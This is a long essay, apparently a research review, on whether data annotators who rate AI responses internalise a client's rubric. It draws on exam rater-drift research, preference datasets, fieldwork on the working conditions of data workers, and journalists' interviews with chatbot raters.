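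People can keep an AI's bias after they stop using the AI. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people performed a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI, then made the same errors when they continued without it. A follow-up paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), describes the task in more detail. Participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. They knew this rule from the start and could apply it well unaided, yet they still picked up the AI's errors.

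In the follow-up, participants classified 60 samples with the AI and 25 without it. Warning them about AI errors reduced the bias they acquired, but even with a warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study from medical practice, in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The study's researchers believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them.

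Annotation resembles these experiments when a project corrects its annotators often. Like the participants, annotators make many judgments, have little stake in any single one, and receive a standard from outside. But the participants judged questions with right answers, such as whether a face was sad or a tissue sample diseased, so they had some reason to treat the AI's verdicts as information. An annotator can attribute a reviewer's preference for A over B to the client's taste. She can also read the rubric, so she knows where the standard comes from, whereas the participants had to pick up the AI's bias from its answers. The benefit of warnings suggests that this awareness would give her some protection.

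### The best-supported route

Evidence that judging changes what people like, in the ordinary sense, is strongest for choosing, because 43 studies avoid Chen and Risen's artefact. But the average effect is modest and seems to depend on a freedom that strict rubrics remove.

Feedback is the better-supported explanation of how a rubric could change an annotator, because it is the only one of these routes in which experiments show people adopting another judge's standard and still applying it after that judge has gone. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study also kept a standard they had learned from corrections. The evidence concerns questions of fact over short periods, so it supports carry-over more than internalisation. It also implies that the corrections may matter more than the rubric's text. If two annotators use the tomato rubric and a reviewer corrects only one of them whenever she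 favours B, she is more likely than the other to go on choosing A after the project ends.

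## Do ratings drift toward the rubric over time?

If corrections slowly teach annotators a client's standard, their ratings should move closer to the rubric over weeks of work. Exam organisations have tracked their raters for decades, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on whether the essay is read on the first day of marking or the last. They call changes in a rater's scoring over time rater drift, and they mostly worry about movement away from the rubric. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) uses a 1992 definition in which raters "unintentionally redefine their scoring criteria or standards over time". *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) had already defined drift as a progressive departure, within one scoring session, from criteria that the raters used to share.

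### Four kinds of drift

A rater's severity drifts if she starts scoring everything lower or higher, as when a bad mood leads her to mark every answer down. Her accuracy drifts if her scores move closer to or further from the scores experts give the same work. Her use of the scale drifts if, for example, she starts crowding her scores into the middle. The weight she gives a criterion drifts if it comes to matter more or less in her overall verdict, as when she used to forgive a missing explanation and now rejects answers for it.

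Quellmalz separates drift within a session from what she calls scale instability, in which raters apply the criteria differently from one session to another. An annotator can rate consistently all day and apply a different standard the next morning.

Some kinds of drift are much easier to detect than others. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT) using a Rasch multi-faceted rating*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) tried statistical tests on simulated scores. The tests worked well when raters became at least moderately more or less severe, or moved at least moderately toward or away from the middle of the scale. They caught more than half of the changes in accuracy from practice or fatigue only when the effect was very large. A study that finds no change in accuracy may therefore have missed one.

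### Separating a harsh rater from a poor answer

A low score may mean that the answer was poor, that the criterion was demanding or that the rater was harsh. Researchers usually separate these with the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre published in 1989:

ln(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = Bₙ − Dᵢ − Cⱼ − Fₖ

Here Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater j gives response n a score of k on criterion i, Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the probability of a score of k − 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. Bₙ is the quality of the response, Dᵢ is the difficulty of doing well on the criterion, Cⱼ is the rater's severity, and Fₖ is the extra difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k. When the right-hand side is zero, the two scores are equally likely.

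To allow for drift, a researcher adds a term for each rater in each period t:

ln(Pₙᵢⱼₖₜ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ₜ) = Bₙ − Dᵢ − Cⱼ − Gⱼₜ − Fₖ

Gⱼₜ is the difference between the rater's severity in that period and her usual severity. It stays at zero if she doesn't drift. Suppose she is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4, and Gⱼₜ then rises from 0 to 0.5. The odds of a 4 against a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.61, so if she gives one of those two scores, the chance that it is a 4 drops from 50% to 38%.

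The estimate requires something that stays the same between periods. If every answer is new and all the raters become harsher together, the model cannot distinguish harsher raters from worse answers. Donoghue and Sgammato, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe a common remedy, trend scoring, in which raters in a later period rescore a set of responses from an earlier one.

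Even with the extra term, the model doesn't estimate how much a criterion matters to a rater. A researcher could add another term to test whether a rater has become harsher about explanations in particular, but the rater might mark explanations more strictly without caring more about them.

### Why a change in severity says nothing about values

Suppose that the annotator in the gardener example judges answers A and B without the rubric, and that her overall scores follow a simple rule:

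Overall score = w × rubric points + c × candour − s

The weight w is how much she cares about the qualities the rubric rewards, c is how much she cares about candour, and s is her severity. A would earn 9 rubric points and B 5. Candour is 0 for A and 1 for B. The table gives her scores at the start of a project and after each of three possible changes.

| | w | c | s | Score for A | Score for B | Preference |
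|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | B by 1 |
| She becomes severer | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | B by 1 |
| She cares more about the rubric's qualities | 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 8 | A by 1 |
| She stops caring about candour | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | A by 2 |

An annotator who becomes more severe lowers the scores of both responses in a pair by the same amount, so she still prefers the same one. RLHF most typically uses these preference comparisons, which therefore can't show severity drift, the kind of drift that exam researchers have studied most.

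Average scores can also make a change in the annotator's values look like a change in her severity. When w doubles, her average for the two answers rises from 5 to 8.5, and an analyst who measured only severity would conclude that she had become more lenient. When she stops caring about candour, her average falls to 3.5, which looks like greater severity.

A rise in w is informative only because she is judging without the rubric. If her scores followed the rubric more closely while she was using it, she might simply have become better at her job. Unaided choices between A and B can't distinguish between the last two rows, so a researcher also needs pairs that earn equal points but differ in candour.

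### What exam raters do over time

Raters' severity changes readily. In a 2000 study that Park reviews, Congdon and McQueen followed 16 raters for seven days as they marked the work of 8,285 elementary-school students. The same rater's severity differed significantly between days. In 2009, Harik and colleagues tried to correct the scores in a clinical-skills exam for each rater's estimated severity. The correction worked over a month or two, but after five or six months it was useless or harmful, presumably because the raters' severity had changed.

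These changes often have no steady direction. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* summarises Hung and Wang's 2012 analysis of workers' performance ratings. The raters' severity followed no predictable pattern, although one rater was always the harshest. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* examined five sittings of a clinical exam in which candidates move between 12 stations. It found progressively harsher scoring in one of the 228 opportunities for an examiner to drift.

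Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that raters drifted toward the mean, so that harsh and lenient raters became more alike. They estimated raters' severity in five successive periods as the raters scored an essay from the Golden State Examination, a Californian test. During the scoring, the researchers gave feedback to table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to their raters.

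That is movement toward other raters, and it is also movement toward the rubric only if the group's average already matches the rubric. Some of it may also be a statistical effect, because a rater who looks unusually harsh in one period may look that way partly through estimation error, and will tend to look more ordinary in the next. Hoskens and Wilson planned to compare raters who received feedback with a control group, but the comparison failed, and they believed that the table leaders had contaminated it. Their study therefore can't establish that feedback caused the convergence. In an earlier study that Park describes, Wilson and Case gave raters feedback based on half-day estimates of their severity. Significant drift remained, and the feedback helped some raters more than others.

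Accuracy bears more directly on the question, because exam organisations usually measure it against scores experts gave using the same rubric. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature and composition, which American high-school students take for college credit. The raters had the same rubric and training, but some changed significantly in accuracy as the scoring went on, while others changed how they used the categories of the scale.

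The largest of these studies found drift, but it hardly affected students' marks. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge analysed scoring from 2016 to 2018 in a testing programme that covered several American states. According to their employer's summary, Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), they compared raters' scores with experts' scores for benchmark responses. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly harsher or moderately more lenient, depending on the trait. The cumulative effect on a student's score was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

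That figure is a net effect, so individual raters may have shifted by more than it shows, in opposite directions. The essay result is the most suggestive, because a rater who becomes more lenient about one trait and stricter about another may have changed her priorities. But she may instead have lowered her standard for organisation, for example, while caring about organisation as much as before.

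Raters may have changed even if the effect on their marks is small. Park simulated how drift affects the sorting of essays into the right score categories. Changes in severity made little difference, while changes in discrimination, a rater's ability to tell essays of different quality apart, made more. Few earlier studies had examined discrimination.

These studies give little support to the idea that raters gradually absorb a rubric. If they did, they should need less monitoring over time, but the reported drift persists through training and feedback. The evidence is indirect, though, because the raters always had a rubric to apply and an organisation checking their scores.

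### What preference datasets can show

A researcher looking for drift in preference data has to know who made each choice and when. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a proposal for auditing such data, notes that timestamps are often available but annotators' identities are less reliably so. Records of breaks, workload and what annotators saw earlier are usually missing.

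A few public datasets follow individual annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, in which people rate chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful prompts are, because both let them compare one annotator's ratings of similar items. They note that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or time data needed for this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which looks promising. It holds 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries, with many conversations per annotator, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation. With a date for each choice, a researcher could check whether people's choices and reasons change as they gain experience. HelpSteer3 is less suitable because its creators discarded outlying ratings.

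Nobody appears to have published an analysis of preference data broken down by annotators' length of service. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a similar analysis. They predict that annotators under sustained psychological strain will increasingly favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional validation, and that this preference will grow with exposure to distressing content. But they have no data, and they say testing this prediction requires records that only the companies hold. Their hypothesis also concerns strain rather than rubrics.

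### Changing one's answer is not drift

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat a choice when they have no rubric. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without, and said which they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated the choice 73.9% of the time when they had originally called an answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

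People can be this inconsistent without any change in what they want. Suppose someone's taste is stable, but her judgment is noisy enough that she picks the answer she generally prefers only 80% of the time. She will make the same choice twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is the same as the rate in the retest, excluding people who had no preference the second time.

If ratings drift toward a rubric, most changed choices should move to the answer with more rubric points. Participants failed to repeat 24 choices. If these pairs had involved a rubric, about 12 of the changes should have favoured that answer without any drift, and a standard test would have needed at least 18 to rule out chance at the 5% level. Drift is harder to detect in close pairs because, although a small change in someone's weights would alter her choices there first, those choices are also her noisiest.

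*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, reports labels from two annotators. Each labelled a set of passages that included 80 hidden repeats, and one of the labels was "annoying". The first annotator kept her label on 61 of the repeats. She changed three to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so she was inconsistent without becoming more or less easily annoyed. The second annotator kept his label on 67. On passages from 2026 papers, the share he found annoying was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second, which he labelled on a different day. This jump between sessions is the kind of change Quellmalz calls scale instability, though a line fitted to all his labels would look like gradual drift.

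Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators in larger datasets often rated very similar items inconsistently, meaning that one person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers think the answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A rubric that rewarded balance might have made this annotator consistent just by reminding them which consideration to apply. Ratings that become steadier during a project are therefore weak evidence that anyone's values have changed.

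Inconsistency can still shift a dataset's ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of this pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a company that gradually dropped its inconsistent annotators would see its harm ratings rise, even if the remaining annotators judged exactly as before.

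### Growing into the definitions

The closest evidence of movement toward a written standard comes from annotators labelling manipulation rather than choosing between AI responses. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) trained 25 people to recognise 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written by AI. The group included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

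On average across the techniques, the annotators kept 65% of their labels, which by itself could be ordinary inconsistency. But while the total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, the broad category "Liking" lost 25.2% of its labels and "Labeling", a more specific technique, gained 46.4%. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators were replacing intuitive categories with ones that the definitions tied to particular behaviour.

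The annotators' agreement with one another hardly increased, though it should have if they had all been converging on the same definitions. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, it rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. It rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and not at all among the others. The study had no control group that relabelled the 30 dialogues without doing the work in between, and the researchers held a session after the first round to answer questions about the task. Practice, that session and seeing the same texts again could each account for some of the shift.

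The researchers also interviewed five of the annotators afterwards. Some said they had begun to notice manipulation in everyday conversation without being asked to look for it. This resembles carry-over, although it rests on a few people's own accounts, and they didn't describe a change in what they thought of manipulation. They had probably disliked it before they joined the project, and the definitions helped them spot it.

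### Other reasons why ratings might move

If a company's complete records showed that its annotators' choices agreed with the rubric more in the sixth month than in the first, several things besides a change in values could explain the increase.

Fatigue is one possible explanation for drift, since a tired annotator might fall back on whatever is easiest to check, such as the number of steps, and so appear to have adopted the rubric's cruder criteria. Long projects do change how people work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets in batches. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth, and all three began to give longer runs of the same label. But they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on, so working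 faster does not seem to have made them careless.

Large declines in accuracy seem to be rare. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reanalysed the work of 2,571 people who had sorted photographs into categories, and found only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of a session. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed crowdworkers for up to nine months as they described images, wrote questions about them or checked other people's answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions, while checkers' agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. The busiest 1% of those describing images worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days each. Other workers could verify the answers in these tasks, so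 the results are stronger evidence against fatigue than against a change in taste.

By contrast, people in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tended to become more accurate as they labelled more images, mainly on those in the "barrier-free" category. They may have learned to recognise that category, or merely become more inclined to choose that label.

Corrective feedback is harder to discount because it is also the most plausible way for a rubric to change an annotator's values. It could move her scores toward the rubric at the same rate whether she had changed her mind or was only complying.

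If a client revises the instructions by adding a criterion, everyone's choices should shift that week, whereas people who were absorbing a rubric would presumably change gradually and at different speeds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for abrupt changes around rubric updates, new model versions and changes in a vendor's policies. They consider drift poor evidence of a change in the annotators if it disappears once an analyst accounts for such events and for the topics of the prompts.

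The annotators' choices train the model whose responses they judge, so those responses can change with each new version. Suppose a later version has learned to give three practical steps and admit uncertainty. An annotator who cares mainly about candour will now often choose answers that also score well on the tomato rubric. The average rubric score of her choices will rise from month to month, although w and c are the same as on her first day. Trend scoring avoids this problem by having her judge the same responses, A and B, again after six months. If she still prefers B, the rise came from the new responses rather than from a change in her. A changed choice would be more informative, but it could also mean that her idea of overconfidence widened as blatant cases became rare, as people's idea of blue did in Levari and colleagues' experiments.

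Finally, annotators who disagree with the rubric may leave, producing the kind of turnover Sauder described in law schools. If six of ten annotators prefer answers like A, and three of the other four quit, the share of choices for A rises from 60% to 86%. Clients can speed this up by removing annotators who fail their checks.

Hata and colleagues hired 1,134 workers and randomly varied how accurate their work had to be for it to be accepted. Workers who fell short of a high threshold did not improve to meet it. Many of them left, while those who were already accurate enough carried on as before. Accuracy on a simple task depends partly on ability, which people can't change at will, whereas an annotator can more easily switch her answer from B to A when her pay depends on it. Still, anyone who compared only the average quality at the start and end of such a project would have seen an improvement,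 even though no individual had improved.

New recruits can also change a group. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, people who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer over the training, and the researchers could not explain why. They recruited everyone at once for later studies, which a company that hires continuously cannot do.

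## What do annotators' working conditions and own accounts show?

Annotators have told researchers and journalists what happens when their judgment differs from a client's. Most of the detailed fieldwork concerns people who label images or moderate content, but since 2025 more people who rate chatbot answers have spoken about their work. Their accounts show how strongly employers push for agreement, but show less clearly how that pressure affects annotators' own standards.

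### How projects enforce a standard

Projects can enforce their guidelines before annotators start rating. *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), a study of chatbots that draw on past conversations, required recruits to first read the guidelines, complete training and pass a test on ten dialogues.

Large platforms test annotators continuously. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied an outsourcing company in Argentina and three platforms that employ Venezuelan workers. They analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients between 2019 and 2021. All three platforms used the same automated checks. They showed a worker an item she had already labelled and treated a different answer as spam. They compared her answers with labels they already held. They also compared her answers with other workers' and took the most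 common answer as correct.

If these checks applied to the gardener's question, an annotator who prefers response B would pass the repetition check as long as she always chose B, but it would penalise her for changing her mind after more thought. She would fail the comparison with stored labels if the client had marked A as better, and the comparison with her peers if most of them followed the rubric.

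Workers adapt to the checks. Venezuelan workers write guides for one another in Spanish, with advice on avoiding bans and staying close to the majority answer. That answer may reflect what workers expect the platform to accept rather than what most of them think. The instructions for one rating task included the sentence "We value your individual opinion", followed by a warning that judges who gave low-quality responses would lose the work and their pay.

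Disagreeing could cost workers money. They earned about $20 a week on average, when by their account the Venezuelan minimum wage was about $1 a month. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned between $5 and $12, and workers banned before then lost the money. One woman with diabetes depended on this income to buy insulin.

Other employers put less pressure on annotators. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared seven in-house annotators with 40 from an outside company. The in-house group earned an hourly wage, while the outside group earned money for each accepted conversation, and a reviewer could reject poor work or send it back. Both groups earned well above the minimum wage, but only the outside annotators lost income when a reviewer disagreed with them.

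### Checks that do not require agreement

Strict monitoring does not always push annotators towards a rubric. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, but still removed more than 350 who failed several quality or performance checks. By comparison, 3,603 people contributed to the dataset.

The annotators first completed ten training tasks, including attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave. Annotators also explained their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality. A group could start the main work only after passing 85% of its attention tests and earning a medium or high grade on at least 85% of its explanations. In the main phase, the project asked for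 explanations on 28% of annotations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied their text or seemed to be using AI to write it.

An annotator could pass the attention tests whether she preferred A or B. The requirement to give written reasons was less neutral, because auditors wanted detail and A's four steps are easier to describe in detail than a general sense that B sounds more trustworthy. As in Wilson's poster experiment, having to give reasons could move people towards whichever option is easier to praise, even without a rubric.

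*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses an early project in which Anthropic took a similarly open approach. Anthropic did not filter workers by how often they agreed with its researchers. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and it banned only a few, for very poor work. Developers can therefore choose whether to pressure annotators to agree, and findings from the Venezuelan platforms may not apply to developers that don't.

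### Short timers and changing rules

Many annotators have too little time to apply a rubric carefully. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. Among all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A union has an interest in documenting bad conditions, and the respondents may not be typical, but people who rate answers for Google have made similar complaints.

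Those raters work for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. The journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees for a Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprints on his blog (casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025)). One rater had 30 minutes for each task at first. Six months later she had 15 minutes to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another said the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach consensus, and in her experience the more domineering one "bullied the other into changing their answers".

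Some of the changes reversed earlier rules. Rachael Sawyer, who has rated Google's AI products since March 2024, said that the model could not use racial slurs at all until February 2025, when the rules began allowing it to repeat a slur the user had written. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed.

Time pressure probably encourages habits, while changing rules probably disrupt them. A rater in a hurry has good reason to look first for what she can check quickly, such as the number of steps in A, and with enough repetition this could become automatic. A rater whose rules keep changing has to abandon each habit soon after forming it. She may become skilled at applying whatever standard is current without growing attached to any particular one.

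### Guessing what the client wants

Annotators often defer to the client even when they have no rubric. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. When they asked people at both companies what quality meant, the answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

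One project in Buenos Aires happened to test how annotators work without a client's categories. A potential client asked the team to count and classify vehicles at a petrol station but left the categories up to them, which the annotators found uncomfortable. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, who checked the team's work. The client was comparing several companies before awarding a contract, so the team still had a reason to please it. An annotator who keeps choosing A after her employer withdraws the tomato rubric may likewise be guessing what the employer prefers.

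Elisabeth, a reviewer on the same team, came closest to describing a change of mind. On an earlier project she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded, "I had been wrong all along". The client may have persuaded her, or she may have meant only that she had misread what the client wanted, since the company defines quality as meeting the client's expectations.

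The team in Sofia labelled faces by sex, age group and ethnicity, using seven ethnic categories that the client had chosen. The researcher found the categories far from obvious and asked how annotators could tell, for instance, whether someone was over 65. The question surprised Ali, an annotator who also managed the project. "Everything is clear!" he said, and none of his colleagues had asked him about the labels. Miceli and colleagues call this naturalisation, a term they take from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in which people come to see an imposed classification as self-evident and no longer notice that somebody chose it.

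Naturalisation would be a serious form of influence, because an annotator who thinks a standard is obvious has no reason to question it. But the labels may have seemed obvious to the annotators from the start. Miceli and colleagues observed that most labels matched the annotators' own perceptions, but had no record of what those perceptions were before the job. The same difficulty arises with the chatbot raters in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). These OpenAI contractors help to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and one of their guides specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Many people would want that anyway, so a contractor's agreement with the guide is little evidence of whether it influenced her.

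### Following rules they disagree with

Conflict between a rule and an annotator's own view is easier to see when the annotator feels strongly about the subject. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker interviewed by Miceli and Posada, had to label hateful posts according to an American client's definition. He said that the client would not count a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but that a Latino would read it differently. He kept his own view even though he knew which answer the platform wanted.

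Other workers also distinguished between what the job required and what they believed. Rodolfo complained that his platform expelled people who failed to deliver "what they want or what they think is right". Cecilia's trainers had told her to think like a machine and not like a human, which she described as a job requirement rather than her own belief. Miceli and Posada conclude that workers follow instructions carefully even when the instructions make no sense to them or they disagree with the categories.

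Some GlobalLogic raters also kept standards that their employer discouraged. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer whose employer measured her speed, said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not worry about the content. When she had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she did not know, she judged her work by what it would do for a patient. She imagined someone who had just received the diagnosis sitting in a car and searching for the information she was editing.

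### Do annotators judge differently outside work?

Very little testimony addresses whether rubrics change annotators' values. Miceli and Posada, for example, asked workers about their tasks, routines, working conditions and the local job market. The nearest evidence comes from the GlobalLogic raters. Most of them said they avoid language models or block AI summaries in their browsers, and many discourage friends and relatives from using such tools, because they know how companies build them.

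The job has changed how these people treat AI answers, apparently by making them distrust the product rather than by teaching them to like what the guidelines reward. Habits carried over from rating could still be part of the change. The raters scored answers for factual accuracy and whether they cited accurate sources, and a person who has checked citations for a year may find it hard to accept an answer without them. The raters would then have become more alert to faults they probably disliked already, like the annotators in Markiewicz and colleagues' study who began to notice manipulation in everyday conversation. This differs from coming to prefer A to B, which would have required an annotator to stop caring about something.

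### Obedience or habit?

Strong pressure might not change annotators' values. They would obey to keep their income and disagree in private, as Gonzalo did. Kelman's experiment with schoolchildren, in which strong pressure produced more conformity than conviction, supports this reading. The GlobalLogic rater's account also fits. She had enjoyed helping Gemini give better answers, but when her timer fell to 15 minutes, the tighter limit made her doubt the quality of her work and the reliability of the AI.

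Pressure might instead make the rubric habitual. An annotator who has to choose A hundreds of times a week may stop comparing it with B, whatever her reasons for choosing it at first. This is plausible because participants in the laboratory studies of feedback picked up a biased standard from another judge without any pressure to accept it. However, people can learn a standard only from feedback that makes sense. Juan, another of the Venezuelan workers, lost his account without an explanation, although his accuracy score was high. A ban like that could frighten a worker into following the majority without teaching him what the client considers good.

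In these studies, annotators at the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia accepted clients' standards most firmly. They received briefings and could ask questions, and those in Buenos Aires also had a steady salary. Nati said she felt appreciated there and had a future. People in her position may accept a client's standard because they value their role, which Kelman calls identification, whereas the platform workers had little to identify with. If so, the employers most likely to change annotators' standards are those who treat them well and explain their corrections.

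This comparison is suggestive at best. The companies' annotators often labelled cars and damaged bodywork, on which few people hold strong views, while some platform workers had to judge racism against people like themselves. The subject of the work could explain the difference just as well as the working conditions could. Nati and Elisabeth also appear in both fieldwork studies, so the studies' agreement about the Argentine company is not independent confirmation.

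### Why interviews cannot settle it

How researchers find annotators affects which ones they interview. In Sofia, the company's founder suggested which annotators to interview, and several of them spoke limited English and gave simplified answers. Miceli and Posada reached the Venezuelan workers through online groups where people share complaints and advice. Satisfied workers are probably over-represented in Sofia and frustrated ones in Venezuela, which could explain much of the contrast between acceptance in Sofia and resistance in Venezuela. Many other workers never speak to interviewers. casilli.fr's *New Report by AFP*, a reprinted news-agency report, states that non-disclosure agreements are common in the industry and constrain many workers who might otherwise talk.

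People may not know whether a rubric has changed them, so even candid accounts from a representative group of annotators could be wrong. An annotator who has suffered application capture could honestly say that the job has not affected her values. Someone who complains about a rubric every day may still have picked up habits from it. Ghafouri and colleagues' point that people construct opinions on the spot also applies here, since few annotators will have considered whether a rubric has changed them before an interviewer asks.

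Memory is another obstacle, because an annotator interviewed after a year of rating has to recall how she judged answers before she started and may mistake her present standards for her earlier ones. Sawyer clearly remembers a stricter rule when she says that responses that were unacceptable last year are now "perfectly permissible". But her account cannot show whether she had always held that standard or had learned it from the guidelines she applied in her first year.

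### How long does anyone use one rubric?

Any lasting effect presumably takes time, and many annotators get little of it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. It paused after she had worked for two days, and the company then cancelled it. Days later she was rating chatbot conversations on another project, which began with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

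Others stay longer, though not always using the same criteria. Futurism mentions Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months.

| Annotators | Length of work | Standard they applied |
|---|---|---|
| Katya, first project | 2 days | One project's requirements |
| Students in *Interpersonal Memory Matters* | About 2 weeks | One set of guidelines |
| Annotators for Zhang and colleagues | Two waves, each under 4 weeks | Their own opinions |
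| Mercor's sample project | 2 months planned | One ranked list of criteria |
| Katie Williams | 6 months | Not reported |
| A GlobalLogic rater | Over a year | Five projects, with changing guidelines |

Annotators may make few judgments even over a few weeks. The median annotator in Zhang and colleagues' study made 67 comparisons, far fewer than the 300 trials in which Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up an AI's bias. The busiest annotator completed 249 conversations, while the median was 26, so averaging across annotators can obscure a small group with much more exposure.

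Jobs also end abruptly. Workers told Bansal that repeated layoffs in 2025 had left GlobalLogic with roughly 1,500 raters. According to the AFP report, data labellers in Kenya say the platform Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024. People who lose their jobs this way no longer have the daily practice that might sustain whatever they learned.

Annotators with long experience do not necessarily work under strong pressure. In the comparison of in-house and outside annotators, five of the seven in-house annotators had at least five years' experience. The outside annotators, whose pay depended on acceptance of their work, were generally less experienced, and 16 of the 24 who reported their experience had less than three years.

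An annotator who moves between projects for years may still absorb what the rubrics have in common. She would be unlikely to develop a lasting preference for brevity if one client wanted answers under 150 words and the next wanted them longer. But if client after client rewards clear structure and practical steps, she practises looking for them on every project and could learn to favour answers like A, even if no single rubric lasted long enough to teach her that.

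## What would internalisation do to the AI trained on the ratings?

The effect on an AI depends on why its developer asked people for their judgment. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own over how a model behaves, because they represent the people it affects.

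Annotators who believe in a rubric submit the same scores as those who only comply with it. Internalisation can therefore affect the AI only through their other judgments, such as those on cases the rubric doesn't settle or in later projects that simply ask which response they prefer.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne's clearest example of extension is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Here internalisation is mostly harmless and may help, because no instructions cover every case and annotators who share the researchers' standard will judge the remaining cases much as the researchers would. Coyne thinks extension suits questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should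 sound excited or neutral, because they have no correct answer and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks.

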